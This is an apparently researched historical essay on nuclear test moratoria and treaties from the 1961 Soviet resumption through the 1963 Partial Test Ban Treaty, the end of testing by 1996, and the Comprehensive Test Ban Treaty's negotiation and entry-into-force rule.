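Khrushchev explained the decision at length on 6 September to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who had come to Moscow with an appeal from the non-aligned states. The Soviet minutes, published as the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), show him putting Berlin first. He said that the Soviet Union had proposed a German peace treaty and the West had replied with threats of war, which left two choices, "to capitulate to the West" or to show Soviet military might. He acknowledged that the tests made things harder for Kennedy, whose opponents would accuse him of giving in to intimidation if he compromised.

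The quarrel over Berlin helps explain the timing and the publicity. It was already serious when Khrushchev met the scientists in July, a month after Vienna. But the border was closed and the American reinforcements came after that meeting, so neither can have caused the decision. The talk of giant bombs was useful mainly for frightening people. Khrushchev told Nehru that his country did not need many of them, and Kennedy said that no existing Soviet missile seemed able to carry one of that size. The American Joint Staff was not much frightened. Its officers thought Khrushchev must know that the United States could already "knock Russia 'off the map'".

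Burr and Montford write that the Soviet military was pressing Khrushchev to break the moratorium. American scientists also suspected this, because the Soviet forces wanted warheads for mobile missiles. Khrushchev's own account of pressure from his scientists is less reliable. He had already ordered them to resume testing when he told McCloy that he was resisting them, and the only objection on record from the July meeting was Sakharov's, which was to testing. The other scientists may well have been keener to test than Sakharov, but Khrushchev had a reason to present himself to an American as a moderate under pressure.

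The French tests are the weakest explanation. Tsarapkin complained about them at Geneva in March, and after France's fourth test, on 25 April, he warned that more might compel the Soviet Union to resume. Khrushchev raised them with Nehru, asking why nobody appealed to the French. But he had not resumed testing after France's three tests in 1960, and four explosions in the Sahara would hardly require a programme of anti-missile tests and multi-megaton bombs.

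The tests in the series suggest that warhead design was a motive. According to Kennedy, more than half were meant to develop new weapons, especially light, high-yield warheads. Fourteen had yields of one megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total of that size to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium. Others measured the effects of explosions at high altitude, which mattered for missile defence. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, also thought the Soviets were trying to develop more sophisticated warheads that needed less nuclear material for the same effect.

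Khrushchev complained to Nehru that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the three Western powers. He also claimed that it was stronger than the United States. In his memoirs, however, he wrote that he had refused inspectors because they would have found the country "in a relatively weak position".

The Soviet Union already had good reason to test because it believed it was behind in warheads. By the summer of 1961, it expected little from the test-ban talks and thought the Americans would soon resume testing. The Berlin crisis then gave it a justification for testing and ensured that other governments would pay attention.

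### Was it a violation?

Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had "callously" broken its moratorium. His best evidence is the Soviet pledge of August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, since neither the United States nor Britain had resumed by 1 September 1961. Kennedy also reminded Khrushchev of his 1960 statement that if any nation broke the moratorium, others would be "forced to take the same road". Nehru, who was allied with neither side, told Khrushchev that the public had thought nuclear tests were over and that Khrushchev had done much to create that belief.

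A defender of the Soviet decision can argue that the moratorium had already ended. Since the end of 1959, the United States had promised only to give notice before testing again, and the Soviet government also gave notice, though only two days in advance. France, a Western ally, had tested four times. American officials were also preparing nuclear explosions and discussing how to announce them.

The three powers had never made an agreement, so the Soviet Union did not violate one by resuming tests. Kennedy's account of a moratorium to which both sides had "voluntarily subscribed" leaves out that the American moratorium had lapsed. But the Soviet government had made its own promise, and American preparations did not release it because the promise's condition concerned tests, not preparations. Only the French tests could have released it, and only on a doubtful reading of the promise. Khrushchev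 did not rely on that reading when he spoke to Nehru. He said he had made the decision "under duress", which may excuse breaking the promise but does not show that it had lapsed.

### The American return to testing

Secret preparation gave the Soviet Union a lead in time, which was much longer in the atmosphere than underground.

| Date | Event | Days from first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1961 | Khrushchev tells his scientists that testing will resume | 53 before |
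| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 0 |
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September 1961 | First American underground test | 14 |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 4 November 1961 | Soviet series ends, on the count of 65 days | 64 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces an atmospheric series | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American atmospheric test of the series | 236 |

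The first American test came quickly but was small. Kennedy had wanted something larger than the first Soviet explosion, which the Americans by then put at 100 kilotons. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him that a large test was impossible before 15 September, and the shot that day yielded 2.6 kilotons. Betts had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they learned. Bradbury had protested on 1 September, before the first Soviet explosion, and his senior staff thought it would be a national blunder for the United States to be "mousetrapped" into testing before the Soviet Union.

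The laboratories could act within two weeks because many of their people had stayed in related work, preparing peaceful explosions and seismic experiments. The Nevada site had also kept its contractors, weather and radiation-safety staff, and firing system. In the epilogue to Ogle's book, his editors attribute this to luck rather than planning.

The US government had dissolved Joint Task Force 7, which ran its Pacific nuclear tests, on 30 June 1961, ten days before Khrushchev spoke to his scientists. In September, an Atomic Energy Commission official estimated that large tests overseas would need at least three months of preparation, while small atmospheric tests in Nevada could begin within weeks.

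The delay of nearly eight months was partly Kennedy's choice. He waited two months before announcing that preparations were under way. He then held back his final approval while he and Macmillan tried once more to get a treaty, and he worried about how a photograph of a mushroom cloud over Nevada would look. Preparation and diplomacy overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay each caused.

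Once the Pacific series began, aircraft dropped 24 bombs near Christmas Island to test designs. The high-altitude shots from Johnston Island showed that the organisation still had much skill to recover. In June the range officers destroyed one missile and its warhead in flight because they had lost track of it. Another missile exploded 59 seconds after launch and scattered debris over the island. The Bluegill shot succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in late October 1962, and the series ended in early November. By Burr and Montford's count, the two sides together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

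### What American reviewers thought the Soviets had gained

The first American assessment was alarming. Time's *The Atom* describes a National Security Council meeting at which Kennedy's advisers considered a report from a committee under the physicist Hans Bethe, based on radioactive debris, seismic records and measurements of heat, sound and light. According to the magazine, the reviewers concluded that the Soviets had made "giant strides" in thermonuclear weapons and were catching up quickly in tactical ones. The Soviets had also greatly increased the yield per pound of their warheads, where the Americans had led, and seemed to be ahead on missile defence. Kennedy saw the gloomy faces around him and asked what his advisers had expected after so many tests.

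By December, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but thought it could lose it in two or three years without atmospheric tests. Kennedy made the same argument publicly on 2 March. He said that the autumn tests by themselves "did not give the Soviet Union superiority in nuclear power", but that they had given Soviet laboratories a mass of data for the next two or three years. They had also prepared the way for another series, which he said could be dangerous if the West made no further progress.

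By 1962 American officials were even less worried. In April a group of government analysts judged a Soviet breakthrough unlikely. They thought a missile defence might protect Moscow and a few other centres, but that American missiles could get past it with decoys. Around July the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States, which still led in small, high-yield warheads. The Soviet Union had therefore gained useful knowledge and a head start of several months, but had not overtaken the United States. By resuming tests, it had also given the United States a reason to test in the atmosphere again, as Sakharov had warned.

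### Kennedy's case against another moratorium

In the March address Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that the Soviet Union had used the previous year's talks to keep the West from testing while it prepared in secret, and that another halt without controls would let it do the same. He also rejected the suggestion that the United States could protect itself by staying ready to test at any moment. "Particularly in a society of free choice", he said, the government could not keep the best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on alert until another country broke its word. He said his government had examined the idea thoroughly and found it "impossible of execution".

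The collapse of the Pacific organisation supports him, and so does the decline of the American readiness programme after 1963. A treaty ended American atmospheric tests that year, but the Joint Chiefs insisted that the country remain able to resume them promptly. The Air Force provided instrumented aircraft and a special wing to fly them, and the laboratories took part in regular exercises. As atmospheric testing became less likely, money and attention went elsewhere. The programme effectively ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the requirement. Ogle's editors, who give this account, were test veterans and opposed a ban, but the programme's decline is documented.

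It had still lasted about twelve years, four times as long as the moratorium, so Kennedy's "impossible" was too strong. The underground test of September 1961 is also evidence against his claim. The scientists had kept their skills fresh by doing other work instead of sitting on standby. Ogle's editors likewise conclude that a country can respond quickly if it keeps the essential people busy with closely related and clearly useful work.

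Kennedy also combined two separate Soviet advantages, acting first and secrecy. The Soviet government could plan for a date because it was going to act first, as could any government that chose to break a halt. The side that waits has to keep its laboratories ready indefinitely, which would cause a problem with morale under any political system. An open society does have more trouble hiding its preparations, as the reporters' visit to Nevada showed.

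His remedy did not quite fit the problem either. The treaty the West proposed in April 1961 provided for control posts and inspections of suspicious events, which would have helped to catch a hidden explosion. But the Soviet Union announced its tests and carried out most of them in the open air. It had hidden its preparations, which the proposed inspections were not designed to find. A treaty would have made resuming tests a clear breach of law and therefore more politically damaging, but the United States would still have needed people who could resume its own testing.

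## How did testing come to a halt between 1963 and 1996?

Kennedy had ruled out another uninspected moratorium, so he could seek either a full test ban, with inspectors on Soviet soil, or a narrower ban that needed none. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued about the full ban until July 1963, then agreed on the narrower one in ten days. The treaty moved their testing underground, where it continued for almost three more decades.

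### The quarrel over inspections

In *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy (1962) insisted on inspections because seismographs alone still could not identify most underground events. To identify one, a team had to visit the site, study the rocks, measure radioactivity and drill. Kennedy said inspectors would see at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory a year, mostly in earthquake regions far from military centres. The Soviet government had once accepted three inspections a year, but since late 1961 it had refused any inspections, calling them espionage.

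Burr and Montford explain that the usual American demand for 20 inspections a year came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. American air force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, so sampling a fifth would probably have required fewer inspections. Their work was so secret that the mistake took years to come out. By late 1962 the American government thought 8 to 10 inspections would be enough to deter cheating.

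On 27 August 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan said they would accept either a complete ban with inspections or a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected both. In the autumn Khrushchev offered two or three sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", an idea from a meeting of Soviet and American scientists. Kennedy replied that his scientists would need many more, and his science adviser did not think the stations could replace inspections.

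After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he would accept two or three inspections a year, which he took to be the American offer. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this misunderstanding to two conversations, held without an interpreter, between Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, only two of which had to be in regions without earthquakes, which may explain the smaller number.

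In January 1963, Kennedy announced a pause in underground testing in Nevada to help the talks along (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The pause was short, and the United States carried out 43 underground tests that year.

The Americans eventually lowered their demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviets stayed at three. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area each team could search, who would serve on the teams and which tremors qualified for inspection, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Even with a deal, Kennedy would have needed the Senate's consent, and the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban. They argued in April that the United States could keep its lead "only through an energetic test program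 in all environments".

### The Moscow treaty

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Three weeks later Khrushchev publicly called for a ban that left out underground testing. When the talks opened on 15 July, he said he would allow no inspections, not even the two or three he had offered in December. The negotiators turned to the limited treaty the West had drafted the year before.

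Both sides believed their own instruments could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. It also let the weapons laboratories continue their work, which made it easier to win support for the treaty in Washington.

Few other disputes remained. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a clause allowing withdrawal. Gromyko also wanted a non-aggression pact but agreed not to hold up the treaty for it. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It bans underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and its preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all tests "for all time".

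The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after the White House accepted their conditions, which included continued testing and better means of monitoring the Soviets. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests in the month the treaty was signed. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The table adds up the yearly counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The atmospheric counts include the few underwater tests.

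| Tests | To the end of 1963 | 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| American, Soviet and British, atmospheric | 457 | 0 |
| American, Soviet and British, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| French and Chinese, atmospheric | 4 | 69 |
| French and Chinese, underground | 5 | 177 |
| Indian, underground | 0 | 1 |
| All | 602 | 1,446 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked as a public health measure. The three nuclear powers that signed it never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

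The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did very little to limit weapons development. Its three original signatories averaged about 31 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. The Soviet Union had the most to learn about testing underground, since it had conducted only two underground tests by the end of 1963, compared with 132 by the United States. It later conducted 494 more. The treaty did end the fallout from these countries' tests, which had been the public's main reason to object.

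### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A second treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. The US Senate approved neither for many years, but according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, both governments pledged when they signed the second treaty to stay under 150 kilotons until ratification.

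The United States kept to the limit but accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. The charge was hard to settle because the size of a seismic signal depends on the local rock as well as the bomb's yield. An analyst who does not know the test site's geology can easily misjudge the yield.

### The Soviet halt of 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, tried to bring back the moratorium. He announced that Soviet tests would stop from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The diplomat Safronchuk (1985) passed Gorbachev's statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

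President Reagan refused at once. He said the Soviets were ahead in modernising their weapons, and invited a Soviet team to observe a test in Nevada instead (*Reagan not ready yet*, Papers Past, 1985). The White House gave fuller reasons in a statement on 19 December (Reagan Library, 1985). It cited the Soviet tests of 1961 as proof that moratoria were unreliable, and said that the United States had to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons to deter attack. A complete ban was still a "long-term objective", but only after deep arms cuts, better verification, a fairer balance of conventional forces and a reduced need for nuclear deterrence.

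The argument from 1961 was weak in this case, because the United States had never stopped testing and its preparations were in no danger of lapsing. The second reason was the real obstacle, because better verification alone would not have changed the position of a government that believed its deterrent required testing.

Gorbachev extended the halt three times, the last time to 1 January 1987. When he announced that extension, he challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit later in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). The State Department again refused.

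By December 1986 senior Soviet officials wanted to end their country's unilateral moratorium. In a secret memorandum to the party leadership, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further abstention might harm Soviet security. To keep the political credit for the halt, they proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, to offer to stop again whenever the United States did, and to test about as often as before. They also advised announcing the decision late in the week, when Western newspapers and broadcasters ran their fullest coverage.

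The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on the 26th with an explosion of less than 20 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, its main test site, in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987) quoted a Soviet general who told reporters that the button controlling his country's test ranges was "over there in Washington". Fedchenko counts 23 Soviet tests that year, close to the 25 in 1983 and 27 in 1984, much as the memorandum had proposed.

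Reagan's invitation to Nevada led to joint work on verification. In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments agreed that each would measure the yield of a test at the other's site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together. The scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method that timed how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. After the second test, the White House said the method had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The threshold treaty was finally ratified on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation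 attributes to these experiments.

### Semipalatinsk

The people living around Semipalatinsk did more to stop Soviet testing than either treaty had. On 12 February 1989 an underground test there leaked radioactive gas. Two weeks later the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read on Kazakh television, instead delivered a statement against testing and called a public meeting, according to the chronology in the Wilson Center's *"Nevada-Semipalatinsk" Antinuclear Movement*. The movement that grew from the meeting, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, was named after the American and Soviet test sites. Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) describes a rally of 50,000 people on the steppe that summer and reports that millions joined protests or signed petitions.

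In November the Soviet parliament considered but did not pass a resolution asking the government to look into closing Semipalatinsk and to study the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya more closely. The activists disliked the resolution because they did not want to shift their suffering onto others, and they formed a joint committee with opponents of testing in the Arctic. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing* records a Soviet admission in December that the government had cancelled 11 of 18 planned tests. The seven that remained match Fedchenko's count of Soviet tests in 1989, down from 16 the year before.

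The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was on 19 October 1989. The Soviet Union tested once more, at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990. Nobody announced either test as the last, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that in 1991 crews placed another device at Semipalatinsk and made it ready to fire. But after a coup against Gorbachev failed that August, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site on the 29th.

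In October 1991 Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium on all Soviet tests. He had lost his main test site and was losing control of the country, so he gave up much less than in 1985. After the Soviet Union broke up, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, kept the moratorium and later extended it.

### Congress and the Nevada site

This time the United States responded, through Congress rather than the president. According to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members' votes, the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 on 4 June 1992 to stop American tests for a year unless a former Soviet republic tested. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell then attached a stronger provision to an energy and water spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the provision, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state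 of Texas, and he signed it on 2 October. The last American test had taken place on 23 September.

Section 507 of the law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), set out three stages:

- From 30 September 1992 to 1 July 1993, no tests.
- From then until the end of 1996, at most 15 tests, and no more than five in the period of any one annual report. Nearly all had to be of warheads with modern safety features, such as an explosive that does not go off easily in an accident. The president first had to send Congress a report justifying the tests and wait 90 days, during which Congress could vote to stop them.
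- After 30 September 1996, no tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

The law also required the president to plan for a worldwide test ban by that last date. In effect, Congress had written a conditional pledge into domestic law, and any foreign test would release the United States from it. Under the law's wording, India's tests of May 1998 did so, but the United States did not resume testing.

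The law also meant that the halt would continue unless a president acted to end it. Eisenhower's officials could argue for testing each time his suspension ran out. After July 1993, a president who wanted to test had to produce a report, wait three months and risk a vote in Congress.

Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, used none of the 15 tests. In *The President's Radio Address* on 3 July, Clinton (1993) conceded that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability. But he said the weapons were already safe and reliable, and that testing would lead other countries to resume theirs and would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He extended the halt to September 1994 "as long as no other nation tests".

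China tested three months later, on 5 October, although more than 20 countries had urged it not to, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). Clinton's condition had failed, much as Eisenhower's had in November 1958. He had promised to have tests prepared if this happened, but not to carry them out. The White House said he would decide whether to test by weighing what new tests would add to safety and reliability, how China and others responded to the call for a moratorium, how the treaty talks were going and how testing would affect nonproliferation efforts. He extended the halt in March 1994 for another year, and in January 1995 until a test ban treaty entered into force, provided that states signed one by September 1996. China tested six more times after October 1993, but the United States did not test in response.

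Britain had little say in when its own testing ended. Fedchenko notes that every British test from 1962 on took place in Nevada, jointly with the United States. The 1992 law allowed one British test in each reporting period, counted against the American limit, and only if the president judged it in the American interest. Clinton's decision not to test therefore ended British testing too, and the explosion of 26 November 1991 was Britain's last.

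### The last French and Chinese tests

President François Mitterrand had suspended French testing in April 1992. Jacques Chirac succeeded him in May 1995 and announced the next month that France would carry out up to eight more tests in the South Pacific. Treaty talks had been under way in Geneva since January 1994. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that France and China both said they needed a few more explosions to gather enough data to stop testing for good.

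The first French test, in September 1995, set off riots in Tahiti, where crowds burned part of the airport. Shoppers in Australia, Japan and parts of Europe boycotted French wine and other goods. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the 1974 case, but the judges refused because that case had concerned only atmospheric tests. France stopped after six explosions, the last on 27 January 1996, and Chirac announced two days later that French testing was over. He said France had the data it needed, though the protests may have shortened the series.

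China faced milder protests, although it tested in May 1995, days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Japan froze most of its grant aid to China that August. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium starting the next day.

The dates of the last tests in the table come from the Arms Control Association.

| State | Last test | What ended its testing |
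|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 24 October 1990 | Gorbachev's moratorium of October 1991, which Yeltsin continued |
| United Kingdom | 26 November 1991 | Loss of access to the Nevada site |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Act of Congress of October 1992, then Clinton's extensions |
| France | 27 January 1996 | Chirac's announcement of 29 January 1996 |
| China | 29 July 1996 | Moratorium from 30 July 1996 |

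Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the autumn of 1992, without an international agreement requiring it and more than a year before talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began. Such an agreement had seemed out of reach in January 1991, when the members of the 1963 treaty met to discuss extending it to underground tests. Six non-nuclear states had proposed the change, but the United States made clear that it would block it.

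The French and Chinese decisions to stop testing depended more on the treaty. Both governments expected to sign it soon, so they tested more in 1995 and 1996, hurrying to finish before they signed, and then stopped.

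## What does the test ban treaty forbid, and why is it not in force?

President Clinton was the first to sign the CTBT when it opened for signature on 24 September 1996, using the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The other four original nuclear powers signed the same day. 188 states have now signed and 179 have ratified, most recently Tonga in July 2026. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of them have not.

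### The ban and its gaps

Article I of the treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids parties to set off "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent others from doing so anywhere under its control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in an explosion by anyone else.

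The words "any other nuclear explosion" rule out peaceful explosions, which China had wanted the treaty to allow. China settled for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider this ban. The conference could recommend a change only by consensus, so any party could block it.

The State Department's commentary for the Senate, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, lists many activities the treaty allows. A party may design and build new warheads, replace parts in old ones and use nuclear weapons in war. It may also prepare for a test. Negotiators rejected a ban on preparations because they thought it unnecessary, hard to define and expensive to verify, and the United States wanted to remain able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. The Soviet Union's secret preparations in 1961 would therefore not have broken this treaty. A party worried about activity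 at another party's test site could ask for an explanation or go to the UN Security Council.

### How zero became the limit

The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". When the talks opened in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, the five nuclear powers disagreed about how small an explosion should count. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States wanted a side agreement among the five to permit tests with yields equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests and wanted to forbid any weapon test that released nuclear energy.

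The fullest account of the talks is *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009). Johnson had campaigned against testing for Greenpeace, then reported on the talks for disarmament groups and later interviewed several of the ambassadors. She writes that in 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for the treaty to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tons of TNT. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two physicists at an American environmental group, pointed out that tests of 100 to 200 tons would be enough to let designers study fusion and partly check new warheads. India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material. Western diplomats ridiculed the draft, which would also have banned some laboratory fusion research, but most of the conference opposed allowing even small tests.

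On 4 August 1995 the JASON group, scientists who advise the US government, reported that tests below a kiloton would add little to the safety of the stockpile. On 10 August France, which was being criticized for resuming its own tests, endorsed a complete ban. Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day, and Russia had accepted the same standard by June 1996.

Johnson gives much of the credit to public protest and the letters that flooded the White House. The Acronym Institute, which she co-founded, also gives a simpler explanation based on the bargaining. China would not accept the American limit of four pounds, and the other nuclear powers wanted a much higher one, which the non-nuclear states would have rejected. Zero was the only limit everyone could accept. Clinton found it easier to accept because of the JASON report and the well-funded programme of computation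 and experiments he promised the weapons laboratories in return.

The treaty's zero-yield standard forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the five powers' shared understanding. An experiment may still release some nuclear energy. Suppose each fission in a compressed piece of plutonium causes, on average, 0.9 further fissions. One initial fission then leads to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the reaction dies out. Such an experiment is called subcritical and is legal. If the average rises above one, the reaction grows until the material flies apart, and the test is illegal however little energy it releases. Some of the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 would have failed this standard, although the largest released less energy than half a pound of explosive.

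This understanding rests on speeches and the negotiating record rather than the treaty's text. It also makes a test's legality depend on something outsiders cannot easily measure. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) called the charge vague and noted that it departed from recent American assessments.

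### The right to leave

The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must say what those events were. The United States had first asked for an easier way to leave, at a conference ten years after the treaty's entry into force, but dropped the idea in 1995.

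Clinton said in advance what might make him use the withdrawal clause. His message submitting the treaty, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997), set out six "safeguards". Under the sixth, the defence and energy secretaries would report every year on whether the warheads were safe and reliable. If they lost confidence in a warhead type they considered critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. On this reading, a technical fault in a country's own arsenal could count as an extraordinary event, and other nuclear powers could reason the same way.

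### How 44 states got a veto

For two years, the delegates in Geneva paid little attention to the rule on who must ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. Sweden's draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear powers. Australia suggested 60 without naming any countries, and Japan suggested 30. The United States insisted that the five nuclear powers ratify but was willing to let a later conference waive other conditions.

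Britain, Russia and China said they would not be bound unless India, Israel and Pakistan were bound too. Those last three had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all other states had already renounced nuclear weapons. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring a set number of ratifications did not guarantee that the states that mattered would ever join. He had a point, since sixty ratifications from countries without a weapons programme would not have stopped any tests.

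Their motives differed. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Russia may have feared that China would stay out if India did. Weston said at one point that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, leaving India isolated and more likely to follow. Johnson doubts that all three governments would really have refused a looser rule. One former American official recalled to her a Russian message suggesting that the five powers could conclude a treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, knew nothing of the message and believed that China and Russia would reject any draft without a strict rule.

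Nobody wanted to name the eight states, because that might seem to recognise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 instead required ratification by the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations. On 20 June Ramaker proposed an exception. If 75 states had ratified after five years, the treaty would enter into force for them unless one of them asked for a conference to decide. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected the proposal.

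The final text came a week later. Its Annex 2 lists the 44 states, including the eight, that were taking part as members of the conference on 18 June 1996 and that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. If that takes more than three years, the states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the rule.

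Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon at the end of June. Weston then received instructions to be more flexible, but they came too late to change anything.

### India's objections

India had called for an end to testing in 1954, before any other government. By 1996 it had two complaints about the treaty. The first was that a ban would preserve the five powers' advantage. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests and could go on improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, while India had carried out only one test. India therefore demanded that all parties commit to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, knowing that the five would never agree.

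India's second complaint was about the entry-into-force rule. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India would not accept any wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. At an evening meeting six days later, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. Ramaker stated for the record that the rule imposed no duty on states outside the treaty and allowed no sanctions against them, but this did not satisfy her.

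Disarmament may not have been India's main concern. When other non-aligned states tried to strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament, the Indian delegation would not work with them. According to later reports, Atal Bihari Vajpayee authorised nuclear tests as soon as he became prime minister in May 1996, but his government fell after 12 days, before it could carry them out. He returned to office two years later and went ahead with them.

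The rule still did damage. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in early June that it would turn the treaty into a "hot-button political issue" in India and make a later signature harder. In August Ghose proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough, apparently without making the disarmament timetable a condition. She said India would block the text if it still required India's ratification. Requiring a set number of ratifications from any states would probably not have won India's signature, but it might have avoided the veto.

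India carried out its threat, and also blocked the conference from sending the UN even a report that left out the treaty text. At the last meeting, on 22 August, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask for the text to be issued as an official conference document. The president agreed before anyone could object. Australia then took the document to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September the assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. Ghose said that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later".

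### What a lower bar might have done

The NPT needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. France and China stayed out until 1992, by which time the treaty's rules, inspections and large membership made it awkward to remain outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required ratification by any 65 states. As its entry into force approached, the Clinton administration warned senators that the United States would miss out on posts and decisions in the new organisation, and the Senate consented just in time. Johnson concludes that a low bar can create more pressure to join than a high one, because states that hold out can't stop the treaty from taking effect and are left outside it.

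A rule of 65 ratifications would have brought the test ban into force around 2001. The American and Swedish formulas would not have, because they required all five nuclear powers to ratify, and the United States and China still haven't. Without those two, the treaty would have left out the countries with most of the world's testing experience. But it could have provided for inspections on the territory of its members, including Britain, France and Russia. Russia would also have had to give notice and cite extraordinary events to leave the treaty, rather than simply cancelling its ratification as it did in 2023.

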